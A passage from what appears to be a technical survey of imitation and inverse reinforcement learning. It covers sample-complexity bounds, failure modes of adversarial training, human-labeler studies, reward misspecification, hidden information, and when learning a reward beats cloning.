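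FILTER was tested on simulated walking robots, with 25 demonstrations, and on large mazes. Cloning already matched the expert on the robot tasks, so they were made harder by occasionally replacing the learner's action with a random one. FILTER found good policies with less practice than ordinary reward matching in four of the five environments. For the walking robots, an α of 0.5 worked better than 1, because they have to learn to start moving before they can copy the expert's gait. In the mazes, where finding the way is the hard part, starting every run from an expert state (α = 1) worked best.

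FILTER needs an environment that can start from any state in the recorded demonstrations. Most simulators can do this, but a real car can't be started halfway through a bend at full speed.

### How many demonstrations and how much practice

A learner that searches perfectly is still limited by its recordings, because it copies their chance variation. Swamy and colleagues proposed replay estimation in 2022 to reduce that variation. A simulator repeats the recorded expert actions many times, and the learner matches the averages of these replays. In the earlier example, where 25 recordings split unevenly between two equally likely states, thousands of replays will split almost evenly.

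For small tasks, and for experts that a simple linear model can describe, replay estimation reduces the worst-case gap from order T/√N to order T^1.5/N when the latter is smaller. With T = 100 and N = 10,000, ignoring constants and the number of states, the worst-case gap is about 1 for cloning and direct matching and about 0.1 for replay estimation.

These rates account for the number of demonstrations but not the amount of practice. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, bound both. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, uses its practice episodes to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. In each round it updates the reward, finds all the models that fit the data reasonably well, and follows the policy that looks best under the most favorable of them. This leads it to try actions it doesn't yet know to be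 bad.

To bring the imitation gap below a target g, with total reward scaled to at most 1, MB-AIL needs on the order of:

- σ_E² · log(number of candidate rewards) / g² demonstrations
- σ² · d · log(number of candidate models) / g² practice episodes

σ_E² is the variance of the expert's total reward across episodes, and σ² is a similar variance for practice. The constant d is roughly the number of different situations the learner has to try before it can predict the rest. With a million candidate rewards and g = 0.05, it takes about 55 demonstrations, ignoring constants, when the expert's total reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 1,400 when the standard deviation is 0.5.

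Li and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method needs at least σ_E²/g² demonstrations. Their lower bound on practice contains a factor of e^(−N), which is already below 0.0001 with ten demonstrations, so it establishes a need for practice only when there are very few demonstrations. This fits with Foster and colleagues' results for cloning, which needs a similar number of demonstrations and no practice. The main difference is that cloning's requirement depends on the number of candidate policies and MB-AIL's on the number of candidate rewards, so MB-AIL gains most when the rewards are much simpler than the policies.

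A newer result appears to do better. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that their algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, needs on the order of 1/g demonstrations and 1/g practice episodes, even if the expert acts at random. A target ten times stricter then requires ten times as much data, compared with a hundred times as much at a rate of 1/g².

But g has a different meaning here. Their objective subtracts a penalty for large rewards, with weight α, and penalizes the policy for straying from a reference policy, with weight τ. (This α is unrelated to FILTER's.) A policy can be optimal for this objective and still be worse than the expert, if the reduction in penalty from staying close to the reference outweighs the lost reward. Zhou and colleagues say that their rates don't carry over to the plain imitation gap. Their formulas contain 1/α and 1/τ, so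 if an engineer shrinks both weights in proportion to g, the requirements grow as 1/g² again.

| Method | Demonstrations | Practice episodes | What g measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, deterministic expert | 1/g | None | Imitation gap |
| Cloning, stochastic expert | σ_E²/g² | None | Imitation gap |
| MB-AIL | σ_E²/g² | σ²/g² | Imitation gap |
| Dually Regularized AIL | 1/g | 1/g | Gap with both penalties |

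The table leaves out the horizon and the size of the model classes, which can matter more than g. The practice bound for Dually Regularized AIL includes a factor of T⁵, which is 10 billion for T = 100, so it is unsuitable for planning a budget.

### How training fails

These bounds all assume that the policy and the source of its reward, such as a discriminator, both improve as they should. In practice they often don't, and the discriminator's metrics are a poor measure of progress.

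If the discriminator learns too much faster than the learner improves, it can tell that every step the learner takes is not the expert's. D is then close to 1 and GAIL's reward, −log D, is close to 0 for all of those steps, so a slightly better drive earns barely more reward than a bad one. In the training logs, the discriminator's accuracy stays near 100% while the car's time in its lane doesn't improve. A common fix is a gradient penalty, which stops the discriminator's output from changing too sharply between similar inputs. Updating the discriminator less often can also help.

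Discriminator accuracy near 50% can mean that the learner matches the expert, or that the discriminator is too small to detect the remaining differences. To find out which, an engineer can train a larger discriminator from scratch on new drives. If it easily separates the learner from the expert, the first discriminator was too weak. Tracking a task measure that was not used in training, such as time outside the lane, also helps.

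SQIL, a simpler method from 2019, fails differently because its reward never changes. It gives a reward of 1 for every recorded expert step and 0 for every step of the learner's own, even if the step is good. In Swamy and colleagues' 2021 experiments, SQIL's policies improved for a while and then collapsed, so an engineer who uses it has to know when to stop training. Swamy and colleagues' own method, AdRIL (Adversarial Reward-moment Imitation Learning), keeps updating the reward. In its simplest form, after k rounds it gives a reward of 1 at each recorded expert step, a negative reward proportional to 1/k along the learner's earlier drives, and 0 everywhere else. A formula gives this reward directly, so there is no discriminator network to train. AdRIL scored higher than GAIL on every simulated robot task they tried, over five runs each, and did not collapse.

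It is unclear how much of this advantage would remain against a well-tuned GAIL. For the FILTER experiments two years later, the same group first strengthened GAIL with a gradient penalty, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, a more stable update rule and a different measure of how far the learner is from the expert.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 such design choices in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* Many results confirmed common practice, and some contradicted earlier papers. For a project with human demonstrations, the most important finding was that recordings from trained networks are a poor substitute for human ones. An algorithm chosen for its results on network recordings may do badly with data from people. GAIL's original scores and FILTER's robot tests used trained networks as experts, so a team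 with human recordings may get worse results.

### Routes for Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learns route preferences from the recorded trips of millions of people. The problem has hundreds of millions of states and demonstrations. The resulting policy improved route quality by 16 to 24% worldwide. This study was the largest published real-world study of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

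Route planning avoids much of the practice in the environment that made GAIL slow. The road map already shows where each turn leads, so the learner can practice by computation, without anyone driving. But each time the reward changes, the learner must still compute new routes across a huge graph. To speed this up, the team compressed the graph, split it into regions that many machines could process at once, and found better starting values for the calculation.

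The engineers also combined two kinds of planner. A planner that returns only the best route takes little compute. A policy that gives probabilities to many routes, as in Ziebart's method, accounts better for the variety in real trips but takes a lot of compute. Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, uses the policy for the next part of a trip and the best-route planner for the rest, and they can set the point where it switches.

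### A robot arm that corrects its own plans

*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) applies the same loop to robot arms with cameras. Its method, SAILOR, starts from a clone, a diffusion policy that produces a plan of eight actions by gradually removing noise from a random plan. It then trains two more models on the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. A world model predicts what will happen after a sequence of actions, and a reward model, trained like a discriminator, scores how closely the predicted states resemble the expert's.

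Before each movement, the clone proposes a plan. SAILOR tries 256 small changes to it inside the world model, keeps those that score well, and repeats this six times. The robot carries out only the first action of the best plan, then takes a new observation and replans. If the clone is about to miss the handle of a tool, the search can find a correction without moving the arm.

Every ten rounds of training, SAILOR also relabels its 64 latest attempts with the actions its search would have chosen, and retrains the clone on them. This is a DAgger update in which the search, rather than a live expert, supplies the labels.

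Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a door or sorting groceries into bins. The robot had between 1 and 100 demonstrations, depending on the task, and 100,000 to 500,000 practice steps. Over three training runs with 50 test episodes each, SAILOR beat the diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations on every task and with every amount of data.

The diffusion policy still performed worse than SAILOR when given up to 200 demonstrations, 5 to 10 times as many as SAILOR had, and it stopped improving at around 100. The world model also greatly reduced the amount of practice needed. A version that used the same kind of learned reward but updated the diffusion policy directly, without a world model, could not match SAILOR even with five times as many steps.

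A search this thorough could find plans that score well but fail at the task. The team tested for this by raising the number of candidate plans from the 256 used in training to 2,048, and success rates did not fall.

None of the baselines in the experiments received corrections from a person, so a comparison that matters for choosing a remedy is missing. All the practice took place in simulation. On a real arm running at ten steps a second, 500,000 steps would take about 14 hours, plus the time someone spends putting the objects back after each attempt.

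## What each method assumes about the expert

Most of the experiments so far used a program or a trained network as the expert. Such an expert responds immediately and always returns the same answer to the same question. People are less reliable, and how much this matters depends on the method.

| Method | Assumption about the expert | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Live queries | Stays available throughout training | Many of the learner's mistakes never get a correction |
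| Live queries | Knows the right action in states it would never have entered | The learner copies bad recoveries |
| Live queries | Answers the same way when labeling as when in control | The labels contradict the demonstrations |
| Live queries | Can recover from the learner's mistakes (a small μ) | Corrections come too late |
| Adversarial matching, cloning | Demonstrates the behavior the engineer wants | The learner copies the faults too |
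| Inverse reinforcement learning | Chooses actions according to a known model of how choices follow from rewards | The inferred reward can be wrong, or even reversed |
| All of these | Sees nothing important that the learner can't see | The learner can't tell why the expert acted, and may misread its own actions |

### Labels from people who are not in control

Experiments with laboratory experts rarely test the first three assumptions. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested them in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, where ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations by steering the arm with a game controller. To train one policy, the student then gave 40 more demonstrations. To train another, the student corrected 40 of the robot's own attempts over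 two rounds of DAgger, watching each attempt at half speed and marking with a mouse what the robot should have done.

The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on corrections about 40%.

Inconsistent labels are one likely reason. Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to steer the arm through five more demonstrations, then reproduce their own commands with the mouse. The correlation between the original and reproduced commands was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it, where 1 would be a perfect match. This was probably easier than labeling the robot's failures, since the students were labeling their own successful movements.

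The corrected attempts also contained harder situations. The robot often had to back away or change direction quickly, which the demonstrations seldom required. On held-out data of the kind each policy had trained on, the average error in arm extension was 3.4 mm with corrections and 2.1 mm without. Inconsistent labels and harder situations would both increase the error, so we can't tell from this difference how much each contributed.

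With a perfect simulated expert on 100 random grid worlds, DAgger beat cloning when the learner was a simple linear model. It lost this advantage when the learner was a large decision tree, which could represent the expert, but it still did as well as cloning, whereas it had done worse with human experts.

DAgger did fall behind cloning in a third experiment, where a simulated object had to reach a goal. The object was four times as heavy in one region, which the expert never entered. Outside that region, a single linear rule could copy the expert, and cloning learned that rule. DAgger's early policies strayed into the heavy region, where the expert's correct labels required a different rule. The learner could represent only one rule, so training produced a compromise between the two that never matched the expert. Live queries therefore require a learner that can represent the expert's recoveries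 as well as its normal behavior.

Laskey and colleagues also proved that such a failure can be permanent. In their example, the learner must turn the same way at every junction, and always turning left is better than always turning right. If its first policy turns right, the expert labels the first junction "left" but the next two "right", because right is the best choice on that branch. Most labels are therefore "right", and the learner keeps turning right however many rounds follow. The chance of starting this way falls quickly as the number of initial demonstrations grows.

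The robot study was small and used only two rounds of corrections, so it is weak evidence against live experts in general, but better evidence against asking people to label motor commands from a video. An expert who takes over the controls can feel how the robot responds. The ASkDAgger study asked people about whole plans instead of motor commands.

### Copying the expert's faults

Adversarial matching doesn't assume that the expert is optimal, only that the engineer wants the behavior in the recordings.

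Suppose the recorded driver exceeds the speed limit in 20% of steps and the learner does so in 5%. If speeding is the only feature GAIL's discriminator uses, the reward −log D is 1.61 for a speeding step and 0.61 for a step within the limit. The learner therefore earns more reward by speeding more often, until it speeds as often as the driver.

The εT guarantee still holds, because it compares the learner with the expert. If the true reward penalizes speeding, a learner that perfectly copies a speeding driver loses as much reward as the driver does. Similarly, a learner that matches the combined recordings of a careful driver and a reckless one will be reckless part of the time.

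### The noisy-rational model

An engineer who wants to do better than the expert, or to learn what the expert wants, needs the expert's real reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from using a reward only to imitate. For imitation, the learned reward doesn't have to match the expert's, provided it helps train a good policy. The reward problems discussed in the rest of this section matter much less for imitation.

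To infer a reward, an algorithm needs a model of how the expert's choices depend on it. The simplest assumes that the expert always chooses the best action. The noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

probability of action a in state s is proportional to e^(b · Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and b measures how reliably the expert picks the better action.

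For example, a driver behind a slow truck can overtake (value 3) or wait (value 2). The probability of overtaking is 0.5 with b = 0, e³/(e³ + e²) = 0.73 with b = 1, and 0.99 with b = 5.

Inference runs the calculation backwards. If the driver overtakes 73 times out of 100, b times the difference in value is log(73/27), or about 1. The recordings determine only this product, so the engineer has to assume a value for b. An engineer who assumes b = 2 when it is really 1 will infer a difference of 0.5, which is half the true difference but still favors overtaking.

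Systematic mistakes do more damage. Suppose overtaking is really worth 1, because of the risk of a crash, but the driver underestimates that risk and acts as if overtaking were worth 3. The driver still overtakes 73% of the time, and the learned reward wrongly implies that crashes don't bother the driver much. More recordings of the same driver make this conclusion look more certain.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a simulated person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to notice. A noisy-rational model infers that the nearby reward must be almost as large as the distant one. In simulations with many kinds of irrational expert, assuming noisy rationality did far more harm than the irrationality did when the algorithm modeled it correctly.

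### Separating what the expert wants from how it plans

It would be convenient to learn the model of the expert from the same recordings as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't determine both. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner. Here are three explanations of a driver who always brakes for pedestrians:

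- The driver wants to avoid pedestrians and chooses the best action.
- The driver wants to hit pedestrians and always chooses the worst action for that goal.
- The driver wants nothing and brakes by a fixed rule.

All three predict the same behavior. Any reward fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Without further assumptions, whatever an assistant does on the driver's behalf, some reward that fits the recordings makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

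Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual solution to such problems, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The second explanation differs from the first by little more than two minus signs. The third can be simpler than an accurate account of a real person, which has to describe both the person's goals and their biases. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, which is hard to define, but it is difficult to see a natural choice that would avoid the problem.

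The recordings can't supply the missing information, so it has to come from an assumption about the reward or the planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. One was that the expert is close to optimal. The other was that the engineer already knows the reward on some tasks and that the expert plans the same way on the rest. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, then found the rewards that best explained the expert's choices.

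They tested this on small grid worlds with 12 simulated experts, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or noisy. The table gives the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum:

| Model of the expert | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67% |
| Assumed noisy-rational | 80% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
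| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned with neither assumption | 3% |

The last row is what we would expect from the impossibility result. The rows above it show that fairly weak assumptions can be enough, at least in simulation with 8,000 demonstrations.

Shah and colleagues were less enthusiastic about learned planners, because the neural planner was inaccurate. An exact planner that assumed an optimal expert reached 98% when the expert was optimal, compared with about 87% for the learned planners, but only 9% when the expert was noisy-rational. It averaged 72% over all 12 experts, so the learned planners were the safer choice when the expert's biases were unknown.

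### How wrong can the model be?

No model of a person is exactly right, so an engineer needs to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate worked this out for the standard models, assuming unlimited data.

The noisy-rational model is the most robust to wrong assumptions about the expert. It still leads to the right optimal policies if the real expert takes the best actions most often in every state and takes every other action occasionally. But it ranks all policies correctly only if nothing except the value of b is wrong. The maximum-entropy model similarly tolerates a wrong weight on randomness, while the model of a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no error.

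None of them is robust to a wrong discount factor γ, the weight of each step relative to the one before. Suppose the driver's γ is 0.98 and the engineer assumes 0.99. Take any reward that explains the recordings, then add 990 for entering a roadside café and subtract 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With γ = 0.99, the subtraction counts for 990 and the two changes cancel, so the new reward explains the recordings equally well. With γ = 0.98, the subtraction counts for only 980, so every visit gains 10. Multiplying both changes by 1,000 raises that gain to 10,000, and the café may then outweigh almost everything else for a planner with the correct γ.

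The models also do not tolerate errors about how the environment responds to actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct γ or environment model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. They had expected in 2022 that it would. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Any error in γ or the environment model, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which means the two rewards have almost nothing in common.

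Small errors in the observed behavior can be even worse. If the driver values overtaking 0.01 more than waiting, the noisy-rational model with b = 1 predicts overtaking 50.25% of the time. If the driver values it 0.01 less, the model predicts 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point in the measured frequency therefore reverses the inferred preference. The distance measure overstates this problem because it ignores how much is at stake, and a driver who barely cares loses little if the car chooses wrongly.

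Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also construct a case where a tiny error in the model of the expert leads to a very wrong reward, but it requires an expert whose behavior changes abruptly at exactly the recorded actions. Under stronger conditions, they prove that the average squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the average difference between the model's choices and the expert's. One condition is that only one reward fits the data best. Another is, roughly, that once raising a reward parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes it more likely again.

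Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The researchers cloned a policy from these recordings to stand in for the human, then inferred the pad's position using models that ranged from a near-optimal player to the clone itself. The inferred position improved as the model got closer to the clone, and small errors in the model never produced large errors in the position.

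Skalse and Abate object that several rewards usually fit equally well, and that the squared difference between parameters is a poor measure of how much two rewards differ. By that measure, a reward and its exact opposite can be very close if both are small.

The two sets of results are compatible. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the method could not infer a reward for visiting an imaginary café. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their worst cases, as long as the true reward is still among them. An engineer who can describe the reward with a few meaningful numbers therefore runs a much lower risk of learning a badly wrong reward than one who trains an unrestricted network. Rewards that fit the same behavior can also lead to different behavior in a new environment,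 even when the model of the expert is correct.

### When the expert knows something the learner can't see

Hidden information also affects plain imitation. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a five-armed slot machine. One arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The learner's recordings show the pulls and payouts but not which arm was best.

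In a recording, each of the expert's pulls is good evidence of which arm is best. If the expert pulls arm 3, the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 60%. The learner goes wrong when it chooses the arms itself but treats its own pulls as the expert's. If it picks arm 3 at random and wins nothing, it multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 0.6/0.1 = 6 for the pull, then divides them by 3 for the failure. It now gives arm 3 a 33% chance of being the best, although the correct figure is 8%. Each further failed pull of arm 3 doubles the odds again.

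In one of Ortega and colleagues' sample runs, the learner treated its own pulls as evidence. It pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although arm 1 was the best. When the learner used only the payouts as evidence, it settled mostly on arm 1 in all three sample runs. The car that keeps braking because its last action was to brake may also be treating its own actions as evidence.

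More recordings don't solve this. If the learner pulls arm 3 where the expert pulled arm 1, the recording doesn't show what reward arm 3 would have given. The engineer can't continue with another recording in which the expert pulled arm 3, because arm 3 was probably the best arm in that game.

DAgger solves this problem because the expert, who knows the best arm, labels games that the learner played. Over many games, the learner learns to predict the expert's answer from the payouts rather than from its own earlier pulls. A reward-matching learner can correct its mistake through practice. Its payouts on a wrong arm average 25%, compared with 55% in the recordings, and a discriminator that receives the payouts as input can detect the difference.

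*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) works out when this repair succeeds for hidden facts that stay the same for a whole episode, such as which arm is best. The learner's observations must eventually reveal the fact, and the learner must be able to use its history to act on it. For live queries, the expert must also be able to recover from mistakes the learner makes before the fact is revealed.

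Under these conditions, the average imitation gap per step in a very long episode is at most με with a live expert and ε with reward matching, where ε is the game error that remains late in the episode. The bound for cloning adds up the errors from every step, including the early guesses.

Cloning doesn't always fail. In a similar game with five arms, Swamy and colleagues found that a small change in the expert's reliability or the quality of the feedback could switch cloning from success to failure. A less reliable expert made success more likely, as it does in Ortega and colleagues' game. There, if the expert pulled the best arm less than about 30% of the time, each pull would be such weak evidence that the payouts would eventually outweigh it.

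Swamy and colleagues also trained a simulated running robot to reach a target speed that only the expert could see. The learner could see only whether it was too fast or too slow. Giving a clone the last five steps of history lowered its score, but DAgger's score didn't drop sharply. They didn't test reward matching in this experiment, so only the theory supports it there.

If the observations never reveal the hidden fact, neither remedy can recover it. A live expert can even teach the wrong habit. An expert who can see behind a parked van has no reason to slow down and look, so it will never label that as the correct action.

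### Checks before choosing a method

An engineer can test most of these assumptions on a small sample:

1. **Availability.** Time the expert on 50 labels from the learner's own drives, and multiply by the number the project needs. Compare the first ten with the last ten for signs of fatigue.
2. **Correctness in unfamiliar states.** Repeat the recovery test for μ, but carry out the expert's labels instead of letting the expert take over, and see whether the car still recovers.
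3. **Consistency.** Repeat Laskey and colleagues' test by asking the expert to label their own demonstrations without seeing the original commands. If the agreement is as low as 0.22, let the expert take over the controls instead.
4. **Learnable corrections.** Train a model on the corrections alone and compare its held-out error with that of a model trained on the demonstrations. If it is much higher and the labels are consistent, try a larger model.
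5. **Wanted behavior.** Before adversarial training, count the faults in the recordings, such as speeding or hard braking, and remove the drives nobody wants the learner to copy.
6. **Model of the expert.** Infer the reward on a task where the true reward is known. Repeat with slightly different values of γ, and check whether the best policy changes. Accurate predictions of the expert's actions aren't enough, because a reversed reward can predict them equally well.
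7. **Hidden information.** Ask the expert to drive using only the learner's camera image. If they drive worse, they normally rely on something the learner lacks. To test whether a clone misreads its own actions, change the past actions in its input while leaving the images alone, and see whether it repeats them. If the engineer can draw a diagram of which variables influence which, an algorithm from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) can determine whether imitation is possible when the expert and the learner see different things.

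## When a reward is easier to learn than a policy

Inferring a reward takes more computation than copying actions, and it depends on assumptions about how the expert chooses actions. The classic reason to do it anyway is that the reward may be simpler to learn than the policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued in 2000 that a reward often describes a task much more briefly than a policy does.

### One square in a maze

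Suppose an expert in a loop-free maze of 400 squares always takes the shortest route to the goal and stops there. A reward only has to specify which square is the goal, so there are 400 candidates. A policy has to specify one of up to four directions in every square, so there are up to 4⁴⁰⁰ possible policies.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with a maze. A few routes to the goal can be enough to learn the reward, but learning the policy takes examples of the right direction in every square.

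The difference matters most in squares the expert never entered. If the recorded routes cross 60 squares, a clone that stores a separate direction for each square has learned nothing about the other 340. A learner that knows the goal and has a map can work out the right direction in all of them.

Much of this advantage comes from knowing the map. In a maze without loops, each goal determines the shortest-route direction from every other square, so only 400 of the 4⁴⁰⁰ policies are shortest-route policies. Foster and colleagues' rate for cloning depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. With 100 recordings and a total reward of at most 1, the rate is about 0.06 for the 400 policies but 5.5 for all 4⁴⁰⁰, which is too large to guarantee anything. Cloning restricted to the 400 policies would have the better guarantee without inferring a reward.

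The policy can also be simpler to describe than the reward. In a maze, an expert who keeps one hand on the right-hand wall follows a one-line rule. A clone that sees the nearby walls could learn this rule from a few recordings and apply it in squares it has never visited. A reward for reaching a single goal square would not explain why the expert walks into every dead end along that wall.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as restricted cloning

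In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) turn the observation about the 400 policies into a theorem. They study maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, where the soft-optimal policy is the one that maximizes total reward plus a weight λ times its entropy.

Let V(s) be the most reward plus weighted entropy that any policy can collect from state s onward. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for action a plus the value V of the next state. The soft-optimal policy is then:

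π(a | s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

Taking logarithms gives −λ log π(a | s) = V(s) − Q(s, a). If each action has only one possible result, Q(s, a) is r(s, a) + V(s'), where s' is the next recorded state. Adding this up along a recorded drive cancels every V except the first:

−λ · sum of log π(a_t | s_t) = V(s_1) − sum of r(s_t, a_t)

The left side is λ times the log loss that cloning minimizes. The right side is the loss in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is the best reachable total minus the total on the recording. The two are equal for every candidate reward, so the same reward minimizes both.

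We can check this with the earlier commuting example, where 80% of drivers took the highway and the inferred difference in reward was 1.39. With λ = 1, V is log(e^1.39 + 1) = 1.61 and the average recorded reward is 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11, so the inverse reinforcement learning loss is 0.50. The log loss of a policy that takes the highway 80% of the time is also 0.50.

If chance affects the starting state or the next state, each chance event adds a luck term equal to the value of the state that occurred minus the average value of the states that could have occurred. These terms average to zero, so the equivalence still holds with unlimited data, but they generally don't cancel in a finite set of recordings. If the recorded drivers happened to get more green lights than usual, the reward inferred by inverse reinforcement learning reflects some of that luck as if it were preference, while the likelihood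 depends only on what the drivers chose.

Maximizing the likelihood might therefore use the data better in a random environment, but that optimization problem is no longer convex, so an optimizer can get stuck at a poor solution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method of this kind can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

The theorem also applies in the other direction. Any policy p with bounded log-probabilities defines a reward r(s, a) = λ log p(a | s). Inverse reinforcement learning over all these rewards is the same problem as cloning over the original policies, even in a stochastic environment. A reward network that can represent all of them therefore has no statistical advantage over cloning.

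Learning a reward extracts no more information about the expert from the demonstrations than learning a policy directly. Any advantage has to come from ruling out policies that no plausible reward would produce, which requires knowing the environment well enough to identify them. The learner can gain that knowledge through practice, but it can't learn what the expert wants that way.

### Counting weights

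The comparison then depends on whether the reward or the policy takes fewer parameters to describe. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards that are weighted sums of d features. If one of these rewards explains the expert and the environment is deterministic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions shrinks in proportion to d/N. Earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank only as 1/√N.

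Foster and colleagues had proved the same d/N rate for cloning when the policy has a similarly simple form with d weights. Ignoring constants, learning a reward with 10 weights and cloning a policy with 10 weights both take 1,000 recordings to reach a distance of 0.01. If the policy needs 10,000 weights to describe the same behavior, cloning takes a million recordings to reach the same distance.

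Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, ignoring computation, inverse reinforcement learning is preferable when a low-dimensional reward explains the expert but the policy is hard to write down. Cloning is preferable when a simple policy describes the expert but no available reward produces that policy. They did not test these theoretical results on a real imitation problem.

Learning a reward still has an advantage if the learner will be judged by a reward in the chosen class, because the learner then only has to earn as much as the expert under that reward. It doesn't have to reproduce the expert's trajectories, and the class doesn't have to contain a reward that explains them. Feature matching provides this guarantee, which can hold even when the learner can't model the expert's detailed behavior.

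### When several actions are right

The equivalence relies on each reward selecting exactly one policy. This is a strong assumption when the expert has several equally good options, such as passing a parked van on either side.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) examines this problem for one-step tasks, where the expert answers a question and several answers may be correct. Suppose there are two candidate rewards. Under the first, which is the true one, only answer 0 is correct, while under the second, both 0 and 1 are correct. The expert always answers 0. A learner that answers 0 on every recorded question and 1 on all others fits the recordings perfectly and is always correct under the second reward, but it gets every new question wrong.

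When there are unlimited possible questions, choosing the most likely policy can therefore fail at any sample size, even with only two candidate rewards and two possible answers. Assuming that the expert picks at random among the correct answers could avoid this by leaving one policy per reward, but the assumption is false if the expert favors some correct answers over others, as real experts may.

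Viano and colleagues note that other algorithms can learn from a small class of rewards in this setting. These algorithms don't predict which correct answer the expert will give, so the amount of data they need depends on the number of candidate rewards, not on the much larger number of policies those rewards allow.

### Is checking easier than writing?

In most applications, the reward and the policy are both neural networks, often of the same size. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines why learning a reward first still seems to help.

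The experiments train language models to write summaries. The training data are pairs of summaries with the better one labeled, but Swamy and colleagues argue that similar reasoning applies to demonstrations. The direct method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred summary relative to the rejected one. The two-stage method first trains a reward model on the same pairs. The policy then writes 25 new summaries of each text, and DPO trains it on the ones the reward model ranks highest and lowest.

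The two-stage method's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the difference stayed about the same as Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of preference data. The method had no extra human judgments to learn from, because its reward model was trained on the same labels and people did not label the new summaries. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal optimization, the two approaches give the same policy if the reward class contains exactly the functions that policies can express as sums of log-probabilities.

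They tested several explanations, using the same optimizer, starting model and data for both methods:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More training steps | Same number of steps for both | Difference remained |
| Better control of drift from the starting model | Same penalty for drift | Difference remained |
| Extra samples make optimization easier | Nearly three times as many texts | Almost no further gain |
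| Reward models make better use of varied data | All training summaries from one policy | A second stage still improved on DPO |

They favor the explanation that checking a summary is simpler than writing one. Even networks large enough to represent complicated functions tend to need fewer examples to find simple ones. The first stage would then find a simple reward, and the second would search only among policies that are good for simple rewards, while direct training would have to search among all policies. As in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem, the advantage comes from a restriction, but here the restriction comes from how networks learn rather than from an engineer's choice of features.

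Some evidence suggests that checking summaries is simple. When the policy wrote several summaries and a reward model picked one, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

Two further experiments removed the supposed difference in difficulty:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, producing a summary should be about as easy as checking one. The second stage improved the win rate by about 1% at most.
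- **Word overlap.** The reward became ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human summary. A perfect checker would need to store that human summary, and anyone who had it could simply copy it. The second stage brought no improvement, although another round of DPO still helped slightly.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither fully rules out other explanations. A two-word summary leaves little room for any method to improve. In the word-overlap test, the reward model does not receive the human summary as input, so its rankings may have been inaccurate, and training on inaccurate rankings would not help under most explanations.

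Checking is not always easy, either. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to judge its own answers, with limited success, and using the model as a judge did not improve the policy. The main experiments used a judge with 32 billion parameters, and the paper concluded that the judge has to be more capable than the model it trains. This differs from the result for summaries, which may be easier to judge than mathematics.

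### A model that can check but not write

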